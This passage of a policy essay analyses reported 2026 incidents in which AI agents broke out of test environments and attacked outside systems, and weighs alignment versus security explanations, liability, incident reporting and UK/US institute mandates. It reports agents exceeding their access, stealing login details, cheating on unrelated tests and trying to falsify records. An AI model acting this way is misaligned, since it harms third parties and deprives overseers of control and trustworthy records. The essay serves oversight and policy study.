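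Anthropic's figure comes to about one incident in 47,000 runs, and the institute's to about one in 12. These rates can't be compared directly to judge how well the agents behaved, because Anthropic's test environment was supposed to be sealed. Most agents there would have had no chance to attack anyone, while the institute's agents had the chance in every run. A figure like Anthropic's, published alone, would mainly measure how well a company seals its tests.

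Pinsent Masons mentions a suspicion that the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products. That is hard to believe of the Hugging Face case, since the victim announced the attack before OpenAI did. It is also hard to believe of the UK institute, which has no product to sell and had to admit a mistake of its own.

### A failure of alignment

The newsletter AI as Normal Technology summarized the two main reactions in September. People who work on AI safety mostly saw an alignment failure, because the systems had pursued aims their developers never intended. They expect the problem to grow as agents become more capable and learn to hide their reasoning.

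Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Mother Jones quotes her as saying that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Nobody has a scale for measuring this, so the figure mainly reflects how alarmed she is. thezvi (2026) wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the case matched safety researchers' predictions in more ways than he had expected.

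What the break-ins show depends heavily on what the agents had been asked to do. Lovely raised this question in *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know*, soon after OpenAI's disclosure. If OpenAI had told its models to show off their hacking, they might just have taken the instruction too far, but if they cheated whenever it helped them score, the problem would be much more general.

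Later disclosures suggest that the problem is more general. OpenAI said that its agents had also cheated in tests that had nothing to do with hacking, including one on a protein database and one on a spreadsheet. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies what AI agents can do and why, told reporters that this suggested the problem had deeper roots. An Australian case is even stronger evidence, because an ordinary research question led to a break-in. During training in June, OpenAI asked an experimental model how much public money the state of Victoria spent per person on medicines for skin complaints. When the model could not find the figures, it broke into a government statistics service and downloaded internal files and login details, SMARTmania reports. OpenAI says the model did not reach patient records.

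The behavior of the three Claude models is weaker evidence. The contractor made the same kind of mistake with each model and they responded differently, which suggests that a model's training affects what it does with access it wasn't meant to have. But one incident per model is far too few to show that newer models are safer.

### A failure of ordinary precautions

According to AI as Normal Technology, cybersecurity practitioners mostly saw the break-ins as cases of companies neglecting basic precautions, and much of the technology industry outside AI agreed. Holding those companies responsible doesn't require a theory of the agents' motives, just as a court doesn't need to know why a guard dog bit a passer-by if the firm training it kept it in a yard with a broken gate.

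Joshua Saxe, who was the technical lead for AI security at Meta, said in the ChinaTalk interview *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, a testing company and the UK institute had all had such incidents within about a year, so the industry knew what could happen and still left out basic measures. He blamed a culture like a graduate student lab's, in which people work 60 hours a week to get products out. The UK institute conceded part of this argument when it acknowledged, according to Eastern Eye, that it should not have given agents unrestricted internet access without closer supervision.

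Many in the field are also fairly confident about the future. The experts in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) accept that AI models pose real risks but think people can largely control them with familiar security measures and policy choices.

This confidence rests on a record of dealing with everyday crime, which may be a poor guide to the worst cases. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* says that, unlike specialists in pandemics or finance, the cybersecurity community has no culture of modelling catastrophic risks. Insurers know how large the losses could be, and Lloyd's of London does not cover severe state-backed cyberattacks.

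Saxe also said that agents had broken out inside OpenAI twice before, and that the company thought it had fixed the problem. This fits the security account less well. A security fix normally holds, but when an agent keeps trying other ways out, the company has to ask why it does so, as alignment researchers are doing.

The two accounts explain different parts of the same event. One concerns why the agents tried, the other why they were able to. In a simple model with invented figures, suppose that one test environment in 100 has a gap, and that one agent in 12 will use a gap to attack an outsider. The chance of an attack in any run is then

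1/100 × 1/12 = 1/1,200.

Halving either number halves the risk, so both communities can help reduce it. But multiplying them is only valid if gaps appear by accident. If agents search for gaps, more capable agents will find more of them, and an environment that was secure enough last year may not be now. Security practitioners are right that better precautions matter, but those precautions also have to keep improving for as long as agents keep searching, as alignment researchers rightly argue.

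### Who should judge whether a system is safe

By October the disagreement had become a dispute about authority. The TIME article *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, 2026) described two communities that clash over how to keep AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe.

Senator Bernie Sanders invited Cotra and two other prominent voices on AI risk to brief senators on 16 September. The next day, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, objected in *Secure What Is Already Here* (2026) that nobody from cybersecurity, forensics or incident response had been in the room. He also mocked predictions of doom by asking who had cashed in a retirement account. This is a poor test, because someone who sees a 10 percent chance of dying within a decade still sees a 90 percent chance of needing the pension.

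His complaint about the briefing is fairer. The Hugging Face investigators had to work out what happened from records that the agents had at times tried to falsify. Forensic specialists do this for a living, and they might have had useful advice about an analysis tool that accepted the agents' account too readily.

In *Be a good AI ancestor* (Help Net Security, 2026), Lisa Thee thinks cybersecurity already has the right method for making AI safety enforceable, which is to define red lines, test whether systems cross them, and make companies prove that they comply. The method works well for a rule such as "no agent may reach the internet during this test", but less well for one such as "no agent may want to deceive its operators", which nobody can yet test reliably.

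METR wants outside researchers to investigate the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The researchers would examine whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's fix would address the cause. A security audit would not normally cover either question.

Part of the quarrel comes from vocabulary. *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care* describes its author's attempt to sell AI security advice to ordinary organisations. Most cared little about highly capable AI or long-term risks, but they did care about privacy, compliance and their reputations, which were often different names for the same problem.

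Security auditors can better judge whether a test environment was properly sealed, while alignment researchers can better judge whether a model is likely to attack it from inside. Expertise in either field does not answer two questions from a computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026): whether companies or governments should decide what counts as misalignment, and whether the people who decide will mostly live in the United States.

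### Who the adversary is

Security work normally starts by identifying an adversary. When the attacker is a malfunctioning product, the answer depends on who is asking.

| Who asks | Who is the adversary? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | No outsider; its own product acts like one | Find out why, and limit what the product can reach |
| The victim | Whoever is in its systems, person or program | Shut the intruder out and repair the damage |
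| A regulator | Possibly nobody, in law | Decide whether the developer took enough care and who should pay |

OpenAI made the agents and was also one of their victims. The Indian Express reported that the agents had entered a group of computers inside the company and obtained login details that exposed some internal data to the public internet. Security teams have long planned for trusted employees who steal from the firm, and an agent that does this calls for similar precautions. But an employer can replace a dishonest employee, while the agents involved, perhaps 700 of them, came from two models, so OpenAI has to change how it trains those models.

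Hugging Face could start defending itself without knowing anyone's intentions. Co-founder Thomas Wolf recalled in ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* that the company's security team saw many simultaneous attempts, some clumsy, and soon concluded that this was no ordinary human attack. He said the attackers stole no critical data. The company still had to close the gaps and review more than 17,000 recorded events, as it would have after a break-in by criminals.

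The company asked commercial AI models to help with the analysis, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It ended up using GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers. Safeguards meant to prevent misuse had slowed down the victim of an attack. A developer that had tested them only against criminals would not have noticed the problem.

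When an AI agent breaks into a system and nobody meant it to, regulators and prosecutors face a legal difficulty. In Britain, the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person who intends to gain access and knows the access is unauthorised, so there may be no offender. Product safety law applies different tests, such as whether the maker sold or used something defective. An official who insists on finding an adversary first could conclude that nobody is responsible for an attack by 700 agents.

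Some security specialists have widened their definition to include AI attackers. In *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, the founder of the Australian company Mileva Security Labs describes a security problem as one in which an external actor, "human or AI", tries to manipulate a model. This definition still doesn't fit the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents were external to the company they attacked but internal to their developer, and they were after the company's computers more than any model.

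### What each account would have governments do

People who see the break-ins as a failure of alignment will want research into its causes and investigations long enough to find them. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. People who hold this view also have a reason to slow development when nobody understands a model's behaviour. OpenAI has partly done this by pausing training and tests in which its most capable models use tools, until it has stricter safeguards.

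If the failure was in the precautions, the easiest remedy is to require them before a test begins and have somebody check that they are in place. This could start at once because it needs no scientific advance. It would also help against human intruders, which better alignment alone would not.

Both accounts support compulsory reporting of incidents. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, an American Democrat, told The Indian Express that he believed the OpenAI case was unprecedented but could not be sure, because companies choose whether to report such incidents. OpenAI apologised to Australia on 28 September and admitted that it should have told the authorities sooner what it had found. A reporting rule should cover any unauthorised entry by an AI system into someone else's computers, whether or not a person ordered it. If the rule covered only "attacks", a company could delay reporting for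 weeks while it decided whether an incident was one.

METR and Lee also both support outside investigation, although they would probably choose different investigators. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, wanted neutral investigators to have the kind of access that American officials get after a plane crash, by law if necessary. Air crash investigators are a good model because they check the same wreckage for both mechanical faults and sabotage.

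The two accounts also disagree about how far companies should be liable. In April, before the summer's incidents, the cybersecurity policy specialist Robert Knake proposed a compromise for software in general, in an interview with Harvard Gazette (2026). A company would be liable for a bad outcome only if it had not taken certain basic precautions. He feared that liability for every error would "kill off software development". AI as Normal Technology argues that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do.

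An example with invented figures shows what the choice could change. A break-in by a company's agents would cost outsiders £20 million, and without precautions the chance of one is 10 percent a year. Basic precautions cost £100,000 a year and cut the chance to 2 percent. Adding close supervision costs another £100,000 a year and cuts the chance to 0.5 percent.

| Precautions | Yearly cost to the company | Average yearly harm to others |
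|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £2 million |
| Basic | £100,000 | £400,000 |
| Basic, plus supervision | £200,000 | £100,000 |

Under Knake's rule the company would buy the basic precautions and stop, because it would then owe nothing. The supervision would prevent £300,000 of harm for £100,000, but other people would get the benefit. Full liability would give the company a reason to pay for the supervision.

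Knake's rule suits problems that everyone knows how to solve, and many security practitioners see the break-ins that way. If alignment researchers are right that capable agents will find ways around standard precautions, a list of basic steps will keep going out of date, and victims will bear the cost. Full liability therefore seems the better rule for companies that run hacking agents. Full liability would still do little about the disasters that Cotra fears, because a company can't pay for damage that costs far more than it owns, and insurers such as Lloyd's already refuse some of the largest cyber risks.

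### The distinction and the division of responsibility

Safety and security are still separate problems after the break-ins, and engineers need separate words for them because each needs its own repairs and tests. If Hugging Face repaired every weakness the agents used, OpenAI's next model might still tend to attack someone else. Hugging Face would also still need protection from criminals, even if OpenAI removed that tendency from its models.

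The incidents are a reason not to use the distinction to assign responsibilities. If a company's security team handles adversaries and its safety team handles unintended behaviour, both could miss an agent probing another firm's computers. The security team would see a colleague's experiment rather than an adversary, and the safety team would recognise the behaviour but wouldn't be watching the network. Saxe blames haste for what happened at OpenAI, so this gap may have played no part there. But companies could easily create such a gap, and the kind of joint management that *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* recommends would close it.

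Governments can create the same gap when they write a mandate. After its own incident, the UK institute informed the National Cyber Security Centre, which deals with cyberattacks, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which deals with personal data. The institute could also recognise what had happened, because its remit still included loss of control. The American centre's list of tasks omits loss of control, so an official who followed the list closely could investigate the Hugging Face break-in as a demonstration of hacking skill and never ask why the agents had done it.

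## Whether narrow mandates have displaced other work

Others may still study a subject that a government leaves out of an institute's mandate. But critics of narrow mandates often claim that the included subjects draw attention, researchers and money away from the omitted ones, an effect known as crowding out. Testing this causal claim requires comparing what happened with what would have happened under a wider mandate.

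Whether a narrow mandate has displaced other work depends on what the institute would have done under a wider one, which nobody can observe, and on what other bodies did afterwards. Suppose a government plans an institute with 100 staff, 15 of them studying bias, but then narrows its mandate so that all 100 work on weapons and hacking. Bias research loses 15 posts if nothing else changes. If the government also pays for 15 new bias researchers at the equality regulator, the work has only moved. If the director of the wider institute would have assigned only two people to bias, the loss is at most two posts.

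A common argument is that talk of human extinction distracted from present harms by increasing the hype and investment around AI. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success brought in the investment, and the investment then made more people worry about extinction. They accept that technology executives could distract from present harms when they oppose regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

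### Public attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists in Zurich, provide the best evidence on attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people for three online experiments: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they differed in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much each would matter.

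The extinction stories raised participants' belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a scale of 1 to 5. They did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the February experiment, belief that AI could cause these harms rose by 0.18 points. In June, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

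One result fits the distraction claim. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale of 1 to 10. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, about three would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold. The larger June experiment found no drop, but it recruited only Americans, so it did not repeat the test on Britons.

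*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that concern about one danger from AI usually adds to concern about others, and treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. Hoes herself was more cautious, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

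Her caution is right, because the experiments tested only how a few headlines affect a reader in one sitting. An editor with room for one AI story may have to choose between extinction and a biased benefits system. The experiments compared readers with people who read nothing, so they could not measure what readers lose when the extinction story replaces the other one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals. It considers the effects on institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulation unsettled, and mandates work mainly through those channels.

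Specialists also do not seem to have stopped worrying about social harms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts could each name three main concerns from a list of 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first at 26.8 percent, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5 percent and disinformation at 22.1 percent.

Stories about extinction may not hold enough attention to displace much else. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on existential risk have failed to produce sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

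### Separate groups of researchers

Research papers are easier to count than attention. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used lists of keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics. They defined "safety" as technical work on keeping AI reliable and under control, and "ethics" as work on fairness, accountability, privacy and effects on society.

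Roytburg and Miller classed 2,874 papers as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between authors in the same category. They conclude that the division between safety and ethics exists in the structure of research as well as in rhetoric.

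Some of their other numbers make the division look milder. They emphasise that a few well-connected people hold the two communities together, since the top 1 percent of authors account for 58 percent of the shortest co-author chains between the communities. But the figure was still 52.9 percent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people writing with many others, which would happen even without a division.

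They also measured the share of author pairs connected by a chain of up to five collaborations. Among pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, the share was 16.9 percent, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random. Among pairs of ethics researchers, it was only 15 percent, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly less well connected to one another than to safety researchers. Of all authors in the network, 51 percent had a mixed record.

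Even a complete separation between the two fields would not prove that one had displaced the other. Dentists and cardiologists rarely write papers together, but that does not mean cardiology takes money from dentistry. Evidence of displacement would be, for example, a funder with a fixed budget giving more to safety and less to ethics, or researchers leaving one subject for the other because that was where the jobs were. Roytburg and Miller did not track grants or careers. They mention the distraction argument as one source of tension between the fields but do not try to settle it.

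The equal number of papers is weak evidence against displacement. Two of the 12 conferences specialise in ethics and fairness and supplied 1,349 of the papers, so a different choice of conferences could have changed the balance. The totals also can't show how many ethics papers there would have been if governments and companies had spent less on safety.

The separation may still affect a public institute through hiring. If its first recruits come from technical safety research, most of their past colleagues will have a similar background, and so may the next recruits. The institute could come to neglect a subject this way without anyone deciding to drop it.

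### Risks without an owner

Companies also decide which risks to take responsibility for, and they publish those decisions in dated documents. *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Maynard, 2026) compares the safety and compliance documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta from 2023 to 2026. An "orphan risk" is an important risk that an organisation's risk management arrangements do not cover. (Maynard developed an earlier version of the paper with Anthropic's model Fable 5, then rewrote it himself.)

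His main example is persuasion. In December 2023, OpenAI published a framework that rated four kinds of risk from low to critical: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, models acting autonomously, and models persuading people to change their beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion because the new version covered only severe harms, meaning those that would kill or badly injure people in the thousands, or cost the economy at least several hundred billion dollars. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse, which have no published thresholds and no responses fixed in advance.

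In May 2026 the subject returned as "harmful manipulation" in a document OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown, and attributes the return to the new laws.

Maynard identifies four filters that determine which risks companies include when they write their own lists: whether a risk can be measured, how severe it is, whether it can be audited, and how much managing it would disadvantage the company against competitors. He calls the gap between a company's list and the regulators' list the "safety differential". A biased hiring tool would not meet OpenAI's threshold for severity no matter how many applicants it rejected, because it would cause few deaths and the losses would be unlikely to reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

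Maynard's example is better evidence about the effect of narrow definitions than the conference papers, because it follows one company and one risk through two rule changes. OpenAI gave up a public commitment in 2025, but the example doesn't establish whether the company also moved staff from work on persuasion to cybersecurity, which crowding out would require.

### What the UK institute studies now

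The UK's AI Security Institute still worked on manipulation after it changed its name. The table compares its founding plan, the first tests it published and its later work. The institute says those first tests covered cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, and how well safeguards held up.

| Subject | Plan of November 2023 | First published tests | Work by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, biology and chemistry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
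| Loss of control | Yes | In part, through tests of agents | Yes |
| Fraud and other crime | Mainly cybercrime | Only hacking | Yes, with its own team |
| Manipulation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wider social effects, such as harm to young people | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | No | Outside its focus |

Three months after the renaming, the trade association techUK (2025) reported that the AI Security Institute was investigating whether AI could cause widespread social disruption or manipulate people's opinions. The institute has since set up a Societal Resilience team, whose concerns include chatbots that have influenced young people towards self-harm, AI tools that undermine learning in schools, and financial instability as AI agents interact.

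A separate team at the AI Security Institute studies human influence. In April 2026 the institute published work on reducing sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In June it released a test, in five languages and in both text and speech, of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* has one chapter on loss of control and another on societal impacts.

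The institute therefore did not drop social questions in general when it was renamed. The clear exception is bias, which Peter Kyle removed from the plan. However, the first published tests had not covered bias, and there is little sign that he stopped a large programme of bias tests.

He may have had more effect on grants. Before the renaming, the institute had invited applications on how AI might reinforce social biases in transport or emergency services. In March 2025 it opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for research on preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. Each project could receive up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, so the money would pay for at least 25 projects. A study of whether an AI dispatcher sent ambulances more slowly to poor districts would have fitted the earlier call much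 better than the later one. No figures are available for the earlier programme's spending on bias, so the size of any loss is unknown.

A list of publications is also an imperfect measure of effort. A team of three can produce as many blog posts as a team of 30, and the institute has not published a breakdown of its staff by subject.

### The letter on loss of control

In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was researching loss of control, in a written answer to a parliamentary question about how the government defined it (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The subject became much more prominent in November, when the institute's two directors wrote to the prime minister.

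de Zoete and Burnikell dated their four-page letter 29 November, and the government published it the next day. They were mainly concerned with AI companies using AI to develop their next models. If this process no longer needed people at all, it would be what researchers call recursive self-improvement. The directors wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

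Inc. Russia reported that Claude models did most of the work in 26 percent of Anthropic's research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. It also reported that the average OpenAI researcher was managing agents whose daily output equalled nearly six eight-hour working days, compared with about half a day at the start of the year.

This can cause trouble even without full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to give the checking to other AI systems, and a mistake those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their best models internally for months before release, so governments may learn of new abilities late.

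The directors acknowledged that a shortage of computing power or training data, or the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, could slow progress. Many of the figures were the companies' own estimates. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on the same day, adds that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Andy Burnham responded at once. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and plans for an international "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He wants agreement on four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the public should be confident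 that AI is a force for good. The institute is to publish proposed standards, which Inc. Russia describes as voluntary.

The letter suggests how a mandate can influence a government's agenda. The institute had spent three years testing advanced models, so its directors had findings to present to the prime minister. Regulators who deal with discrimination can't test models before release and are unlikely to have comparable findings.

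But Burnham had other reasons to act. A cyberattack had just forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and he said November had brought more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* also cites the institute's finding that, by February, the length of cyber tasks AI can complete alone was doubling in under five months rather than every eight. A prime minister whose institute had a wider mandate would probably have put these dangers first too. Two of his guardrails, openness and independent checks, could also help people whom AI systems treat unfairly, if the government applied them to the companies that sell those systems.

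### Budgets and staff

By May 2026 the UK institute had roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government money. On 24 October the government promised it another £120 million, along with £100 million for a national laboratory to detect and track biological threats with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Downing Street later said the same budget included £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This was in addition to £200 million from the last Spending Review.

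These sums can't be added together or turned into an annual budget, because they probably overlap and the announcements don't give the number of years each covers. The AI Security Institute also runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems behave as intended. With new partners, the project had raised £27 million by February 2026, and the institute announced 60 projects.

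The American centre had a budget of about $10 million in 2026, and no staff figure is available. That budget is too small to have taken much money from other work. Even if Congress had given the whole sum to research on discrimination, the programme would have been modest for a country the size of the United States. The centre's resources look thin even for work on severe risks, and the Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of current testing.

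Crowding out is more plausible in Britain, where the sums are larger, but the new money doesn't prove it. The October announcement followed a summer of break-ins by AI agents. Without the fears they raised, the Treasury might still not have put the £120 million into fairness in AI. It might have spent the money on roads, or not spent it at all.

A wider mandate would still have made bias research eligible for part of the increase. If the institute had kept a small bias team and given it 5% of the new money, the team would have received £6 million. An excluded subject therefore misses out on more money as the institute's budget grows, even when ministers make no cuts.

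### Who took over the work on bias

Kyle's letter of February 2025 left bias to his department's Fairness Innovation Challenge and AI assurance work, but it gave no budget for either and announced no extra staff or money. By contrast, the institute recruited people for its new work on criminal misuse, in the AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*

Burnham then broke up that department, and the government did not say who would take over its work on bias. The equality and data protection regulators kept their legal duties, but neither the October announcement nor Downing Street's later account mentions bias or new money for these regulators.

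No available figures show whether British spending on work to address AI bias rose or fell after February 2025. The government could answer most of this question by publishing how much money and how many staff the institute, the old department and the two regulators have devoted to that work each year since 2023. If the total stayed level, Kyle could fairly say that the work had only moved. A fall would support the critics, though they would still have to rule out other causes, such as general cuts to the regulators.

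No one seems to be responsible for testing frontier models for bias before their release, which makes bias in unreleased models an orphan risk, in Maynard's terms. This testing is now outside the institute's focus, and the regulators have no power to do it.

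## How a security mandate affects access, openness and independence

The UK institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to give it access. Since February 2025 it has asked for this access as a security body. This security role affects who trusts it with secrets, how much it tells the public, and how other governments see its work.

### What secrecy makes possible

If testers publish a jailbreak that works on several companies' chatbots, criminals can use it the next day, while the companies may need weeks to repair their safeguards. Testers who keep the finding secret can warn the companies first and tell the intelligence agencies what to watch for in the meantime. Companies also take less risk in handing over a valuable model to testers who are used to guarding classified material.

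The institute's record supports this argument. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted in July 2026 that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each listed several weaknesses that the British testers had found, but none that the American centre had found. The article also described the institute's close ties to the rest of the British government. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025.

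Ministers pay attention too. Andy Burnham gave Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, a seat at the cabinet table, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. 10 Downing Street said that in November, after talking to the institute, Burnham pressed the leaders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on what they were seeing in their research.

But security work does not guarantee influence. The American centre also tests for national security risks, yet Transformer describes it as sidelined. In April the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's newest model days before the government restricted the model in June, but the results apparently had little effect on the decision. British ministers may listen to their institute because it is larger and has people close to the prime minister, and they might have listened to it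 under its old name too.

### What the public does not see

The clearest evidence that a security approach reduces openness comes from the United States. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), in August the White House was finalising a review process for "closed" models, which their developers tightly control, and it was unclear whether the public would ever see the details.

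The British institute's record on openness is mixed. Around the end of 2025, Raconteur, a business magazine, counted detailed evaluations of only two named models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute had also reported on 22 unnamed models, all of which proved vulnerable when testers made a total of 1.8 million attempts to defeat their safeguards. Both named models came out in 2024, before the renaming, so the institute may have become more secretive since. However, it named the models involved when it reported its own incident in July 2026, and it still publishes on methods. In October it released technical guidance on gaps in the testing of frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).

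Anonymous results show that a problem is widespread, but they don't help a hospital choose between two chatbots. Raconteur advises organisations in regulated industries to test their suppliers' systems themselves. A hospital could check whether a chatbot summarises patient notes correctly, but it is unlikely to employ people who can attack the safeguards as well as the institute's staff can.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Suppose the institute reports that attackers defeated a model's safeguards in 12 of 200 attempts. An outside researcher would want to know which version it tested, how long the attackers had, and what counted as a dangerous answer. If the graders counted vague answers as dangerous, perhaps only three of the 12 would have helped a criminal. Nobody can discover this without seeing the answers. According to Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic have also complained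 that the British and American testers use different methods.

The institute could publish the model's name, the method and the counts at once, and withhold the successful prompts until the developer had fixed the weakness. For the most sensitive subjects, it could let a few vetted outside scientists repeat a sample of the tests. This approach would catch many errors without giving criminals instructions, though it would not satisfy everyone who wants open research.

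Parliament has also had some trouble getting access to the institute. In a letter of 7 September 2026, the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that a request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The delay may have had causes other than secrecy, since the institute spent that summer moving to the Cabinet Office and dealing with misbehaviour by its own agents. Lord Holmes, who has sponsored his own AI bill, called the renaming itself "not helpful" in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026) and thinks it damaged public trust.

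### How Britain lost access and regained it

The American government began to restrict foreign access to frontier models in June 2026. After officials learned of a jailbreak, it barred foreigners, including those working for American AI companies, from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic withdrew the models worldwide for several weeks, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, a peer said Anthropic had been given less than 90 minutes to comply. The government minister in the debate said the British institute had tested both models before their release.

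Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Sam Altman told his staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Under President Trump's voluntary scheme, companies were to share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. But *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reported that OpenAI's executives said the scheme did not exist yet. The White House still called the arrangement voluntary, but by August the government was deciding which organisations could use the most advanced models, according to CNBC's sources, cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

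In early September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for vetted American organisations only. The Financial Times reported that the British institute had not received it, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report in Parliament on 9 September. The government replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, but nobody had confirmed this.

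Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before the companies shared the models with partners, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies" (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

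The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan announced the next day that the institute would keep its early access. He had lobbied for the change, and he said a recent summit with King Charles III had brought ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

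Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports of 24 September and 11 October. The institute had been without Mythos 5.1 for more than five weeks by then, and the date of the White House's request is not public. Narayan named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon among the models under test, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was one of them. The Indian Express noted that ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to any other model.

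The American request probably caused Anthropic's refusal. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the refusal to the request, but Anthropic declined to comment on the Politico report. At the launch it had said only that it was working with the American government to give more partners access, at home and abroad. OpenAI let the British testers examine Astra at about the same time. If the policy applied to every frontier model, then presumably either American agencies had finished reviewing Astra or OpenAI had not waited for them.

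### Whether the name was to blame

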